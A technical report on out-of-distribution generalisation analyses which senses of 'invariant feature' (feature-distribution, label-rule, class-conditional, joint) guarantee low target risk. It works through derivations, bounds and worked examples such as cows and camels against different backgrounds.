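# Invariant features in out-of-distribution generalisation: when they guarantee low loss on the target

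## Background: training in one environment and predicting in another

Supervised machine learning builds a predictor from examples labelled with the right answer. For instance, a hospital might supply chest X-rays with each patient's diagnosis, and a training algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the diagnosis from the image. Most of the theory assumes that the rule will be used on cases of the same kind, and in the same proportions, as the training examples. But in practice people take the model to another hospital, or keep using it after their own hospital buys a new scanner. Out-of-distribution generalisation means predicting well under such a change. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Translating new UN documents is the ordinary problem, but translating requests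 from the public is an out-of-distribution problem because they are more colloquial and use words at different frequencies.

Researchers often hope that some property of the input determines the label in the same way in every environment, so that a model relying on it will also predict well in a new one. How much this guarantees depends on exactly what stays the same across environments.

### Environments, loss and risk

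An environment, which many papers call a domain, is a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. For example, the patients of one hospital form an environment where X is the scan and Y is the diagnosis. The source is the environment that supplies the labelled training data (there may be several), and the target is the environment where people will use the model. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2007) instead defines a domain as a distribution over inputs only, with one labelling rule shared by source and target. The labelling rule may differ between them, so the joint distribution is the safer definition.

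A feature, or representation, is any function φ(X) of the input. It can be as simple as one column of a table, such as a patient's cholesterol level, or as complex as the output of a neural network layer.

A loss function ℓ(f(X), Y) puts a number on how bad the prediction f(X) is when the true label is Y. The simplest is the 0/1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss in one environment:

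R_s(f) = E_s[ℓ(f(X), Y)] in the source, and R_t(f) = E_t[ℓ(f(X), Y)] in the target.

Under the 0/1 loss, risk is just the error rate.

Nobody knows the source distribution itself, so nobody can compute R_s exactly. The average loss on the training examples serves as an estimate, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training, picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled source data. There is a good theoretical reason to trust this. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the standard bound for a finite set H of candidate predictors and n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

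true error − training error ≤ √[(log|H| + log(2/δ)) / 2n].

With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.03. A training error of 2% then means a true error of at most about 5%.

### Why a low source risk is not enough

"True error" in that bound means error in the environment that produced the sample. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can be from its expected value. As Kouw and Loog point out, it doesn't limit how far that average can be from the risk in another environment. For example, if a predictor makes no errors in the source, and the target has the same inputs with every label reversed, the source risk is 0 and the target risk is 1.

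*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example with the same result in which the labels are not reversed. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. It might learn to identify the animal correctly whatever the pixel's colour, or it might learn to answer correctly when the pixel is red and give the opposite answer when it is yellow. The two rules agree on every source photograph, so no amount of source data can distinguish them, but the second is always wrong on photographs with a yellow pixel. Which rule the network learns depends on the defaults of the learning algorithm. No one expects a real network to fail in this way, but the bound above does not explain why it shouldn't.

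The problem in the pixel example is a lack of support overlap, because the target contains a feature value, yellow, that never occurs in the source. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists among the field's settled lessons that guarantees from source data alone are impossible under such a mismatch without further assumptions. But overlap alone is not enough for a guarantee, since the reversed-label target has exactly the same inputs as the source.

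An identity in Kouw and Loog makes the dependence exact. If every pair (x, y) that can occur in the target can also occur in the source, then

R_t(f) = E_s[ℓ(f(X), Y) · p_t(X, Y) / p_s(X, Y)],

where p_s and p_t are the source and target probabilities (or densities). The target risk is the source risk with each case reweighted by how much commoner it is in the target. A mistake on one source case in a thousand costs almost nothing in R_s, and if that case makes up half of the target it costs a great deal in R_t. Estimating the weights directly would take labelled target data, which is what the user lacks.

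Ben-David and colleagues trained a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word with a category such as noun or verb, on Wall Street Journal articles and ran it on biomedical abstracts. With the original word features, the training loss was 0.003, and the tagger got 25.3% of the biomedical tags wrong. Some of that gap could be overfitting, because the 0.003 was measured on the training sentences, not on unseen newspaper text.

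### Three kinds of shift

No method can guarantee low loss on the target if the distribution can change arbitrarily, so researchers restrict the change. A joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(X)·P(Y given X) and as P(Y)·P(X given Y), and each of the commonly named shifts holds one of these factors fixed.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y given X) stays the same. For example, a pollster who asks people on a city's main square whether the city is overcrowded will meet too many people from the centre, but a resident of any given district would give the same answer wherever the pollster stood.

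Under label shift, also called prior shift, P(Y) changes and P(X given Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still in use during a January outbreak. Far more patients are ill in January, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray.

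When the label rule changes, P(Y given X) changes. In an example from Kouw and Loog, a model predicts whether flu patients will have "complications", but when the model is used, the word covers conditions it didn't cover during training, so the same patient can get a different label. This is usually called concept shift. Kouw and Loog and *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), a paper on hospital data, both use the term only when P(X) stays the same.

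Mistaking one kind of shift for another can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose, as Lipton and colleagues do, that the only feature is whether the patient coughs. In an epidemic, the share of pneumonia patients who cough can stay the same while the share of coughing patients who have pneumonia rises steeply. By Bayes' theorem, this label shift also changes the label rule. A doctor who assumed covariate shift would keep using the old probability of pneumonia given a cough, which would now be too low.

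The shifts also differ in the data needed to correct for them. Under covariate shift, the weight in the identity above reduces to p_t(x)/p_s(x), which we can estimate from unlabelled inputs from both environments. Under label shift, it reduces to p_t(y)/p_s(y), the ratio of each label's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. If the label rule changes, the weight still contains P(Y given X) in the target, which we can estimate only from labelled target data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an impossibility theorem showing that adaptation can still fail under covariate shift, even when a single predictor in the chosen class has low error in both source and target.

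### Domain adaptation and domain generalisation

Two research fields work on this problem, and they differ in what data the learner has. In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled source data and some data from the target, usually without labels. An example is a hospital that has a month of undiagnosed scans from its new machine. In domain generalisation, the learner has labelled data from one or more source environments and none from the target, as when a company sells a diagnostic model to hospitals it has no data from. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) made this distinction, and the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) still uses it.

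Adaptation aims for a low R_t on one particular target. In generalisation the target is unknown, and a common aim is a low worst-case risk, which is the predictor's highest risk over a stated set of possible environments. Another possible aim is a low average risk. Arjovsky notes that ERM is essentially the best method for the average if training and future environments are random draws from a common pool and nothing else is known about them. This is a strong assumption when the training data come from two hospitals.

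ERM also ignores which environment each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures. Shuffling makes the test easier but discards the information about which patterns hold across writers.

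### Shape and background

The rest of this report uses a small example, simplified from a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. In their version, a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels stand in deserts, and then misclassifies cows at the beach.

The label Y is cow or camel, with probability 1/2 each. The input has two features, shape and background, and each indicates one of the two animals. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Background matches it 95% of the time in the source and 10% of the time in the target. Shape and background are independent given the label, so their conditional probabilities multiply. In the source, for example, both match the label with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

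| Which features agree with the label | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.855 | 0.090 |
| Shape only | 0.045 | 0.810 |
| Background only | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| Neither | 0.005 | 0.090 |

The predictor that follows the shape is wrong in the last two rows, which have a total probability of 0.095 + 0.005 = 10% in the source and 0.010 + 0.090 = 10% in the target. The predictor that follows the background is wrong in the second and fourth rows, which total 0.045 + 0.005 = 5% in the source and 0.810 + 0.090 = 90% in the target. Given enough data and a choice between these two, ERM selects the background predictor because it has the lower error in the source. The worst-case risk over the two environments is 10% for the shape predictor and 90% for the background predictor.

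Background is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the source but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. It is also a label-flipping feature, since its correlation with the label changes from +0.9 to −0.8. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) analyses environments of the same form, with two bits in place of shape and background. In one case, the stable bit matches the label 75% of the time. The unstable bit matches it 90% and 80% of the time in two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. A model trained with ERM predicts from the unstable bit and gets 90% of the test labels wrong.

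None of the pure shifts describes the cows and camels example. Cows and camels remain equally likely, but the joint distribution of shape and background changes, and so does the probability of the label given both features. When shape and background both indicate a cow, the animal is a cow with probability 0.994 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The probability of the label given shape alone stays the same.

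Unlabelled target photographs would not reveal that fact. They would show that something had changed, because shape and background agree on 86% of source photographs and only 18% of target ones. But a different target, where background still matches the label 95% of the time and shape only about 14.4%, would yield exactly the same unlabelled data, and there the background predictor would have the lower error. One therefore has to assume something about shape to prefer it.

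### The assumption and where it comes from

Informally, the assumption is that the feature that determines the label behaves the same in every environment. "Determines" means that the feature fixes the label's probability rather than the label itself, since shape misses one label in ten. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls this stochastic labelling and argues that it allows for label noise and hidden causes, both common in practice. "Behaves the same" could refer to how often each value of the feature occurs, to the label given the feature, or to the feature given the label. Shape behaves the same in all three senses. Background does so in the first sense, since it indicates "cow" half the time in both environments, even though it is the feature that ruins the prediction.

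The assumption entered machine learning through domain adaptation theory. In 2007 Ben-David and colleagues bounded target error for a representation under which source and target look alike, assuming a common labelling rule and a single predictor that does well in both. They acknowledged that one can construct cases where a rule fits the source but is far off on the target, and said they did not believe such cases arise in realistic problems. The assumption also came from causal inference. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; journal version 2016) started from the observation that a variable's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on anything except the variable itself. The paper traces this idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1944. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues applied it to learned features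 of images with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in all training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies this method to text classification, explicitly assuming that the spurious correlations vary between training environments and the relevant ones do not.

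## Four meanings of "invariant feature" and what each implies for target loss

The joint distribution of φ and Y can stay the same as a whole or only in part. With P_s and P_t for probabilities in the source and the target, the four conditions are:

- Feature-distribution invariance: P_s(φ) = P_t(φ). Each feature value is as common in the target as in the source.
- Label-rule invariance: P_s(Y given φ) = P_t(Y given φ). Cases with the same feature value have the same chance of each label in both environments.
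- Class-conditional invariance: P_s(φ given Y) = P_t(φ given Y). Cases with the same label show each feature value equally often in both environments.
- Joint invariance: P_s(φ, Y) = P_t(φ, Y). Each pair of feature value and label is equally common in both environments.

Joint invariance implies the other three, because the joint distribution determines the feature distribution, the label rule and the class-conditional distribution. None of those three invariances implies another. In the earlier examples, the background of the animal photographs has only feature-distribution invariance, the district of the pollster's respondents has only label-rule invariance, and the cough in an epidemic has only class-conditional invariance.

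### Which combinations imply which

Any two of the three weaker conditions usually imply joint invariance. Feature-distribution and label-rule invariance together always imply it, because P(φ, Y) = P(φ) · P(Y given φ) and both factors stay the same.

Label-rule and class-conditional invariance do so if the labels are noisy. Take two labels a and b, and a feature value z that occurs with both. By Bayes' theorem,

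P(a) / P(b) = [P(a given z) / P(b given z)] · [P(z given b) / P(z given a)].

Every term on the right is the same in both environments, so the ratio of the label frequencies is too. If a and b are the only labels, then P(Y) and the joint distribution are also the same. The argument fails if no feature value occurs with both labels. For instance, a perfect test for pneumonia satisfies both invariances in August and in January, although far more patients have it in January.

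Feature-distribution invariance and class-conditional invariance together imply joint invariance in any two-label problem where the feature is informative. If the class-conditional distributions are fixed and the frequency of label a rises by δ, the probability of z changes by δ · [P(z given a) − P(z given b)]. For nonzero δ, this change is zero for every z only if the feature has the same distribution under both labels, which would make it useless for prediction. With three or more labels, changes in label frequencies can cancel out and leave the feature distribution unchanged, even if the feature is informative.

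Which condition is plausible depends on how the data arise. If the feature causes the label, the causal argument of Peters and colleagues supports label-rule invariance. If the label causes the feature, as a disease causes symptoms, class-conditional invariance is more plausible. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, point out that class-conditional invariance arises when the label causes a feature and the change of environment does not act directly on that feature. Neither argument supports feature-distribution invariance, because a mechanism can stay fixed while its inputs become rarer or more common.

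### The same words for different conditions

Papers use "invariant" for all four conditions, often without saying which one they mean. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) calls a representation domain-invariant if P(φ) is the same in source and target. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) uses "domain invariance" for joint invariance together with sufficiency (once φ is known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label). *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses "invariance property" for label-rule invariance, and cites a 2016 paper by Gong and colleagues as one that assumes it. Wu and colleagues cite the same 2016 paper for class-conditional invariance.

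Some names are misleading. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) uses the term "label conditional invariance", which sounds like class-conditional invariance. But its formula compares the average label at a fixed feature value, so for labels 0 and 1 it is label-rule invariance. The paper's "marginal feature invariance" only requires the average of the feature to match, which is weaker than feature-distribution invariance. For example, a feature that takes the values ±1 in one hospital and ±10 in another can average zero in both. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) has a clearer term for label-rule invariance, "equipredictive representation", but few papers have adopted it. *Respecting Domain Relations* (2020) criticises many methods for seeking domain-invariant representations "without clear definitions", and argues that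 matching the features is too strict because only the prediction rule has to hold across domains.

The same confusion affects an argument in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) study graphs such as molecules and assume that the label is a fixed function of one part of the graph. They call this equivalent to label-rule invariance. A fixed function implies label-rule invariance, but the reverse is false, because shape has an invariant label rule and predicting from shape still gets one label in ten wrong. They also conclude that this causal part has the most stable distribution. That doesn't follow from a fixed label rule, and their argument needs the separate assumption that changes of environment mostly affect the rest of the graph.

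### Joint invariance makes the two risks equal

Of the four conditions, only joint invariance is enough by itself to carry the source risk over to the target. Let g be any function from feature values to predictions, so that the predictor is g(φ(X)). If P_s(φ, Y) = P_t(φ, Y), then R_t = R_s for this predictor. The proof for a feature with finitely many values is:

(1) R_t = E_t[ℓ(g(φ(X)), Y)]

(2) = Σ P_t(φ = z, Y = y) · ℓ(g(z), y), summing over all pairs (z, y)

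(3) = Σ P_s(φ = z, Y = y) · ℓ(g(z), y)

(4) = E_s[ℓ(g(φ(X)), Y)] = R_s.

Line 1 is the definition of target risk. Line 2 groups the cases by feature value and label, which works because the loss depends on X only through φ(X). Line 3 replaces P_t with P_s by joint invariance, and line 4 is the definition of source risk. For a continuous feature, an integral replaces the sum.

The proof places no condition on the rest of the input, so the target can contain backgrounds, scanners or writing styles that never occur in the source. It also doesn't require φ to be a cause of Y. But it applies only to predictors that use φ alone, so it doesn't apply to a network that also uses the background.

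A predictor can have the same risk in both environments even if that risk is high. The predictor that follows the shape has a risk of 10% in both, and one that always gives the opposite answer has a risk of 90% in both. Concluding that the target risk is low therefore also requires a low source risk. The standard bound on true error can show that the source risk is low, and if the chosen predictor uses only a jointly invariant feature, the bound applies to the target as well.

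Source and target risk are equal for every predictor and every loss only if the joint distribution of feature and label is invariant. Suppose some pair (z, y) is more common in the target than in the source. If the predictor outputs the feature value and the loss is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, the risk is the probability of that pair, which differs between the environments. A particular predictor can still have equal risks by chance without joint invariance.

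### When the feature fixes the label exactly

The simplest version of the assumption has no label noise. There is one function f with Y = f(φ(X)) in both environments, and P(φ) is the same in both. In either environment, then,

P(φ = z, Y = y) = P(φ = z) if y = f(z), and 0 otherwise.

The right-hand side is the same in source and target, so this is a case of joint invariance and the equality above applies. Under the 0/1 loss, both risks equal the probability that g(φ) differs from f(φ).

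Aaronson and colleagues prove a version of this for finite samples. Their inputs have n features, and the true rule and the learned rule each depend on at most k of them. Here φ consists of every feature that either rule uses. Suppose φ has the same distribution in training and test. Then, up to logarithmic factors, about (d + k log n)/ε training examples are enough to ensure that, with high probability, every rule of this kind that fits all the training labels has an error of at most ε on the test distribution. Here d measures how rich the class of rules on k features is. The log n factor appears because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter, and going from a thousand features to a million only doubles that term. The guarantee holds even if the other features change so much that no complete input occurs in both environments.

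The stable P(φ) matters here because training rarely finds f exactly. If g agreed with f at every feature value, the target risk would be zero however the values were distributed. But a learned g can be wrong at values that are rare in the source, and its target error stays small only if those values are rare there too.

### Approximate invariance

Two real environments will hardly ever have exactly the same P(φ, Y), so it matters how fast the guarantee degrades. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance,

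TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|.

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common.

For a loss between 0 and 1,

|R_t − R_s| ≤ TV(P_s(φ), P_t(φ)) + E_t[TV(P_s(Y given φ), P_t(Y given φ))].

The first term on the right measures the change in the feature distribution. The second measures the change in the label rule, averaged over the target's feature values.

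The proof goes through an imaginary environment whose features come from the target and whose labels follow the source's rule. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the same construction, at the level of whole inputs, as a reference point for training when target labels are missing. Call its risk R°, and let L_s(z) be the expected loss at feature value z under the source's label rule. Moving from the source to the imaginary environment changes only the features:

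R° − R_s = Σ [P_t(z) − P_s(z)] · L_s(z).

Both distributions sum to 1, so the positive differences add up to TV(P_s(φ), P_t(φ)) and the negative ones to −TV(P_s(φ), P_t(φ)). Since L_s(z) is between 0 and 1, the absolute value of the whole sum is at most this total variation distance. Moving from the imaginary environment to the target changes only the labels. At each feature value, the same reasoning bounds the change in expected loss by the total variation distance between the two label distributions. Averaging this distance over the target's feature values gives the label-rule term, and adding the bounds from the two steps gives the full bound. For a loss between 0 and M, both terms are multiplied by M.

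Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound of this form for two labels, but with twice the total variation distance in the feature term. Mohri's lecture slides, *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, have the same factor of two. The factor comes from adding the sizes of the positive and negative differences, even though they partly cancel. The 2010 bound also allows the label-rule difference to be averaged over either the source or the target, whichever average is smaller. The source version follows from the proof above if the imaginary environment has the source's features and the target's labels.

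The bound cannot be tightened in general, because the background feature attains it. For this feature, the feature term is 0. The probability of a cow given a cow-like background falls from 0.95 to 0.10, as does the probability of a camel given a camel-like background, so the label-rule term is 0.85. The background predictor's risk rises from 0.05 to 0.90, a gap of 0.85, which equals the bound.

Computing the bound is harder. We can find the feature term by counting if φ has only a few values, but Ben-David and colleagues note that it can't be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar stress that without target labels, nobody can check that the label-rule term is small.

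The target may also contain feature values that never occur in the source. The source has no label rule for these values, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* proves that the average difference between the source and target label rules can then take arbitrary values. The bound holds whatever source rule we fill in for the missing values. Filling in the target's own rule gives the tightest bound, because the feature term already counts all the target probability on those values. The paper instead matches source inputs with nearby target inputs and compares the label distributions within each pair. This gives a definite number even without overlap, but the resulting bound holds only for predictors and losses that change gradually with their inputs.

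### Label-rule invariance alone

Many papers assume only that P(Y | φ) is the same on the source and the target. The best predictor from φ is then also the same on both, but its risk can differ.

The best predictor from φ stays the best because the prediction with the lowest expected loss at a feature value z depends only on how likely each label is at z. If those probabilities are the same in both environments, so is the best prediction. Using the best prediction at every value gives the lowest possible risk from φ, however common each value is. This holds only if the prediction can be set separately at each value. A straight line fitted to a curve trades off error in one region against error in another, and the best line changes when one region becomes more common.

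This invented example shows how the risk can change. Clinics examine patients who have a shadow on a scan, and φ records whether the shadow is dense or faint. Of the patients with dense shadows, 98% are ill, so the answer "ill" is wrong 2% of the time. Of those with faint shadows, 30% are ill, so the answer "healthy" is wrong 30% of the time. These percentages are the same at every clinic, but 10% of the shadows are faint at the source clinic and 60% are faint at the target clinic, which sees patients earlier.

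R_s = 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 4.8%

R_t = 0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 18.8%

The risk has almost quadrupled, although the label rule is the same and the predictor is still the best one available from φ. Changing its answer for dense shadows would raise the error there from 2% to 98%, and changing it for faint ones would raise it from 30% to 70%. The risk is higher because a larger share of the target clinic's patients have faint shadows. Only a more informative feature could lower it, so collecting more source data would not help.

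This deterioration is predictable because, under label-rule invariance, the target risk is the sum of P_t(z) · L_s(z) over all feature values. The target clinic can count its faint shadows without any diagnoses, and the source data provide the error rate for each kind of shadow. The general bound is much less informative, since its feature term of 0.5 allows a target risk of up to 54.8%. The bound is loose because it must cover cases where expected losses differ by as much as 1 between feature values. Here they differ by 0.28, and 0.5 × 0.28 gives the observed rise of 14 percentage points.

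A change in P(φ) therefore leaves the risk unchanged if the expected loss is the same at every feature value. For example, the shape predictor gets one label in ten wrong whether the shape indicates a cow or a camel. Its risk would still be 10% if 80% of the target's animals were cow-shaped, under the same label rule. The assumption of Liu and colleagues, Y = f(φ) + ε with noise ε independent of the input, also has this property for numerical labels. If ε has mean zero, the squared-error risk of f is the variance of ε in every environment. But real noise often depends on the input, as it does for the two kinds of shadow.

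Their equation also includes sufficiency, which means that φ contains everything in X that bears on the label. The best predictor from φ is then the best predictor from the whole input. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* points out that if φ is sufficient in both environments and has label-rule invariance, P(Y given X) is also invariant, even without joint invariance. Shape is not sufficient, because the background adds information about the animal.

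### Bounding the target risk by a density ratio

Suppose that label-rule invariance holds and that no feature value is more than C times as common in the target as in the source. In symbols, P_t(z) ≤ C · P_s(z) for every z. Then, for any loss that is never negative,

R_t = Σ P_t(z) · L_s(z) ≤ C · Σ P_s(z) · L_s(z) = C · R_s.

Faint shadows are 0.60/0.10 = 6 times as common at the clinics as in the source, and dense ones are less common. So C = 6 and the bound is 6 × 4.8% = 28.8%, while the true target risk is 18.8%. The bound is too high because it multiplies all of the source risk by six, including the 1.8 points that come from dense shadows.

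This bound is more useful than the additive one if the source risk is very low. With C = 6 and a source risk of 0.1%, the target risk is at most 0.6%. The additive bound would still allow a target risk above 50%, because its feature term doesn't shrink as the predictor improves.

But a single rare value can make C enormous. Aaronson and colleagues use a measure that avoids this when labels are noise-free. For a chosen error level ε, they consider only events with a target probability of at least ε, and take the smallest ratio ρ of source probability to target probability among them. If a predictor errs on more than a fraction ε of the target, it must err on at least a fraction ερ of the source, where enough training data would reveal the mistake. With ρ = 1/6, guaranteeing a target error of 1% means training to a source error of about 0.17%, which takes roughly six times as many examples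 as training to 1%. A feature value that makes up 0.5% of the target and never occurs in the source makes C infinite, but it doesn't reduce ρ to zero at ε = 1%, because any event with a target probability of at least 1% must also include values that occur in the source.

Johansson and colleagues combine the two kinds of bound. Where the source has enough data, they reweight its losses by the density ratio. Elsewhere they leave the weights at 1 and add M times the amount by which target probability exceeds source probability. For a loss between 0 and 1, if 3% of the target's patients had a kind of shadow that no source patient had, they would add 0.03 to the bound. A separate term covers any change in the label rule and is zero when that rule is invariant. They conclude that P(φ) need not match across environments as long as the source covers the target.

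### Feature values that never occur in the source

Without support overlap, no finite C exists, and the problem is not limited to this bound. To see why, let B be a set of feature values with P_s(B) = 0 and P_t(B) > 0, and let the labels be 0 or 1 without noise.

1. Reversing every label in B produces a second possible target that fits the same source data and the same unlabelled target data.
2. At each value in B, any predictor is wrong in one of the two targets, so its two target risks add up to at least P_t(B), and one of them is at least P_t(B)/2.

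If a fifth of the target lies in B, every method therefore has a risk of at least 10% in one of the two cases. Label-rule invariance doesn't exclude either case, because the source has no label rule on B to compare with the target's. Only an assumption about how the rule extends beyond the observed values, such as linearity, could help. Even assuming linearity isn't always enough, because a theorem by Ahuja and colleagues shows that linear classification also requires overlap.

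A predictor with low source loss can have high target loss even when the source and target feature distributions are similar. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, place the source at the odd multiples of a small number ξ and the target at the even multiples. All source points have label 0 and all target points have label 1. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each, and a single labelling rule covers both environments. A predictor that always answers 0 makes no errors on the source and is wrong on every target point.

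They add that giving the missing points a tiny source probability wouldn't change the outcome. Suppose the target's points had a total probability of one in a million in the source. The supports would then overlap, but C would be at least a million. The predictor that always answers 0 would have a source risk of one in a million and a target risk of 1. So the ratio is defined if every target value also occurs in the source, but a useful guarantee needs the ratio to be moderate.

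### The versions side by side

If only class-conditional invariance holds, write r_y for the expected loss on cases with label y, which is then the same in both environments. The risk gap is

R_t − R_s = Σ [P_t(Y = y) − P_s(Y = y)] · r_y,

so it depends on how far the label frequencies change.

| What is the same in source and target | What follows for a predictor g(φ) | What is missing for R_t = R_s |
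|---|---|---|
| P(φ) | Nothing by itself; R_s = 0 and R_t = 1 is possible | The same P(Y given φ) |
| P(Y given φ) | The best g stays best on feature values the source covers; R_t ≤ C · R_s if the density ratio is at most C | The same P(φ), or an expected loss that is equal at every feature value |
| P(φ given Y) | The expected loss for each label stays the same | The same P(Y), or an expected loss that is equal for every label |
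| P(φ, Y) | R_t = R_s for every g and every loss | Nothing, but a low R_t still needs a low R_s |
| One function f with Y = f(φ), and P(φ) | R_t = R_s, as a case of joint invariance | Nothing, but a low R_t still needs a low R_s |
| P(φ) and P(Y given φ), approximately | For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the sum of the two total variation terms | Exact equality of both |

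## The learned predictor must itself depend only on invariant features

A predictor that uses only a jointly invariant feature has equal source and target risk. But ordinary training searches over functions of the whole input, and the existence of an invariant feature that determines the label does not bound the target risk of the function that training finds.

Aaronson and colleagues reduce the red-pixel example to two binary features. The true label is x1, and x2 is 0 in every training example. The rule x1 XOR x2, which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1, equals x1 whenever x2 = 0, so it fits every training label. If x2 is always 1 in the target, the rule gets every label wrong and its risk is 1. The feature x1 is jointly invariant because it has the same distribution and determines the label in both environments, but the rule fails because it also depends on x2.

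### A guarantee for rules that use few features

The finite-sample theorem of Aaronson and colleagues, given earlier in rough form, shows which targets are safe from this failure. It applies to k-sparse rules, which depend on at most k of the n input features, and to noise-free labels. Write f for the true rule and Feat(h) for the set of features on which a rule h depends. The measure of richness d is the VC dimension of the rules available on any given k features, which is the largest number of points that those rules can label in every possible way. In full, for some constant c,

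m ≥ c · [(d + k log n) / ε] · log(1/(δε))

training examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every k-sparse rule h that fits all the training labels has an error of at most ε on every target where the features in A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f) have the same joint distribution as in the source.

The first half of the proof concerns only the source. There are at most n^k ways to choose the k features, so the k-sparse rules are a union of at most n^k classes, each with VC dimension at most d. A counting argument shows that a union of M such classes has VC dimension at most 4d + 10 ln M, which here is 4d + 10k ln n. A 1989 theorem then implies that m examples are enough to bring the source error below ε.

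The second half transfers this error to the target. Neither h nor f depends on anything outside A, so the features in A alone settle whether they disagree. The earlier equality proof, with these features as φ and disagreement as the loss, then gives

P_t(h ≠ f) = P_s(h ≠ f) ≤ ε.

In the XOR example, A contains both x1 and x2, and their joint distribution changes, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the XOR rule on that target. For the rule that outputs x1, A contains only x1 and the guarantee holds. Both rules fit the same training data, so the set of targets on which the learner is safe depends on which rule it returns. A user can read Feat(h) off a sparse model but doesn't know Feat(f), so they can't fully check the condition even with unlabelled target data.

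The joint distribution over A has to match between source and target. In the animal photographs, shape and background each have the same distribution in both, but they agree far less often in the target.

Restricting the learner to rules with one feature would exclude the XOR rule. The paper uses a preference for sparse rules, which depend on few features, to answer a puzzle that Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. All the evidence that emeralds are green also fits the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue afterwards. The grue hypothesis is less sparse because it depends on the date as well as the kind of stone. But this answer depends on how we divide the input into features. A learner whose basic features were x2 and x1 XOR x2 would need both to express the true rule, which outputs x1. Sparsity also can't rule out a feature that matches the true one in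 training. If a third feature x3 equals x1 in every training example, the rule that outputs x3 is as sparse as the true rule and fits as well, but it fails when x3 and x1 differ. Background can substitute for shape in the same way, except that noise makes the match inexact.

### Approximate overlap and noisy labels

The weight ratio ρ introduced earlier relaxes the requirement that the features in A have exactly the same distribution. In symbols,

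ρ(ε) = inf P_s(E) / P_t(E), over all events E with P_t(E) ≥ ε.

The ratio ρ is often 0 when computed on whole inputs, because every target photograph may contain something that no source photograph does. Aaronson and colleagues instead compute it on only the features in A. If this restricted ratio is at least r, the guarantee above holds once we replace ε by rε in the sample size.

With noisy labels, there may be no rule that fits all the training data, so the learner picks one with the lowest training error. Let opt be the lowest source error of any rule in the class. Let λ be the lowest possible sum of source error and target error for a single rule, and let f* be a rule that attains it. If ρ is at least r on A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f*), and the sample contains at least c(d + k log n + log(1/δ))/(r²ε²) examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

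R_t(h) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε.

The proof compares h with f*:

1. If h errs on a target case, then either h disagrees with f* or f* errs too. So R_t(h) ≤ P_t(h ≠ f*) + R_t(f*).
2. On the source, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them errs. With this many examples R_s(h) ≤ opt + rε, so P_s(h ≠ f*) ≤ opt + rε + R_s(f*).
3. Disagreement depends only on the features in A. By the definition of ρ, P_t(h ≠ f*) is therefore either below ε or at most P_s(h ≠ f*)/r.
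4. In both cases R_t(h) ≤ (opt + R_s(f*))/r + ε + R_t(f*). Since r ≤ 1, dividing the last term by r as well can only increase the sum, and R_s(f*) + R_t(f*) = λ.

For the animal photographs, suppose the class consists of rules that use a single feature. The background rule has the lowest source error, so opt is 0.05. The shape rule has the lowest sum of errors, so λ = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A then contains both features, which disagree on 14% of source photographs and 82% of target ones, so r = 0.14/0.82, about 0.17. The bound is 0.25/0.17, about 1.5, which is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. Even a tight bound would have to be at least 0.90, the true target risk of the background rule.

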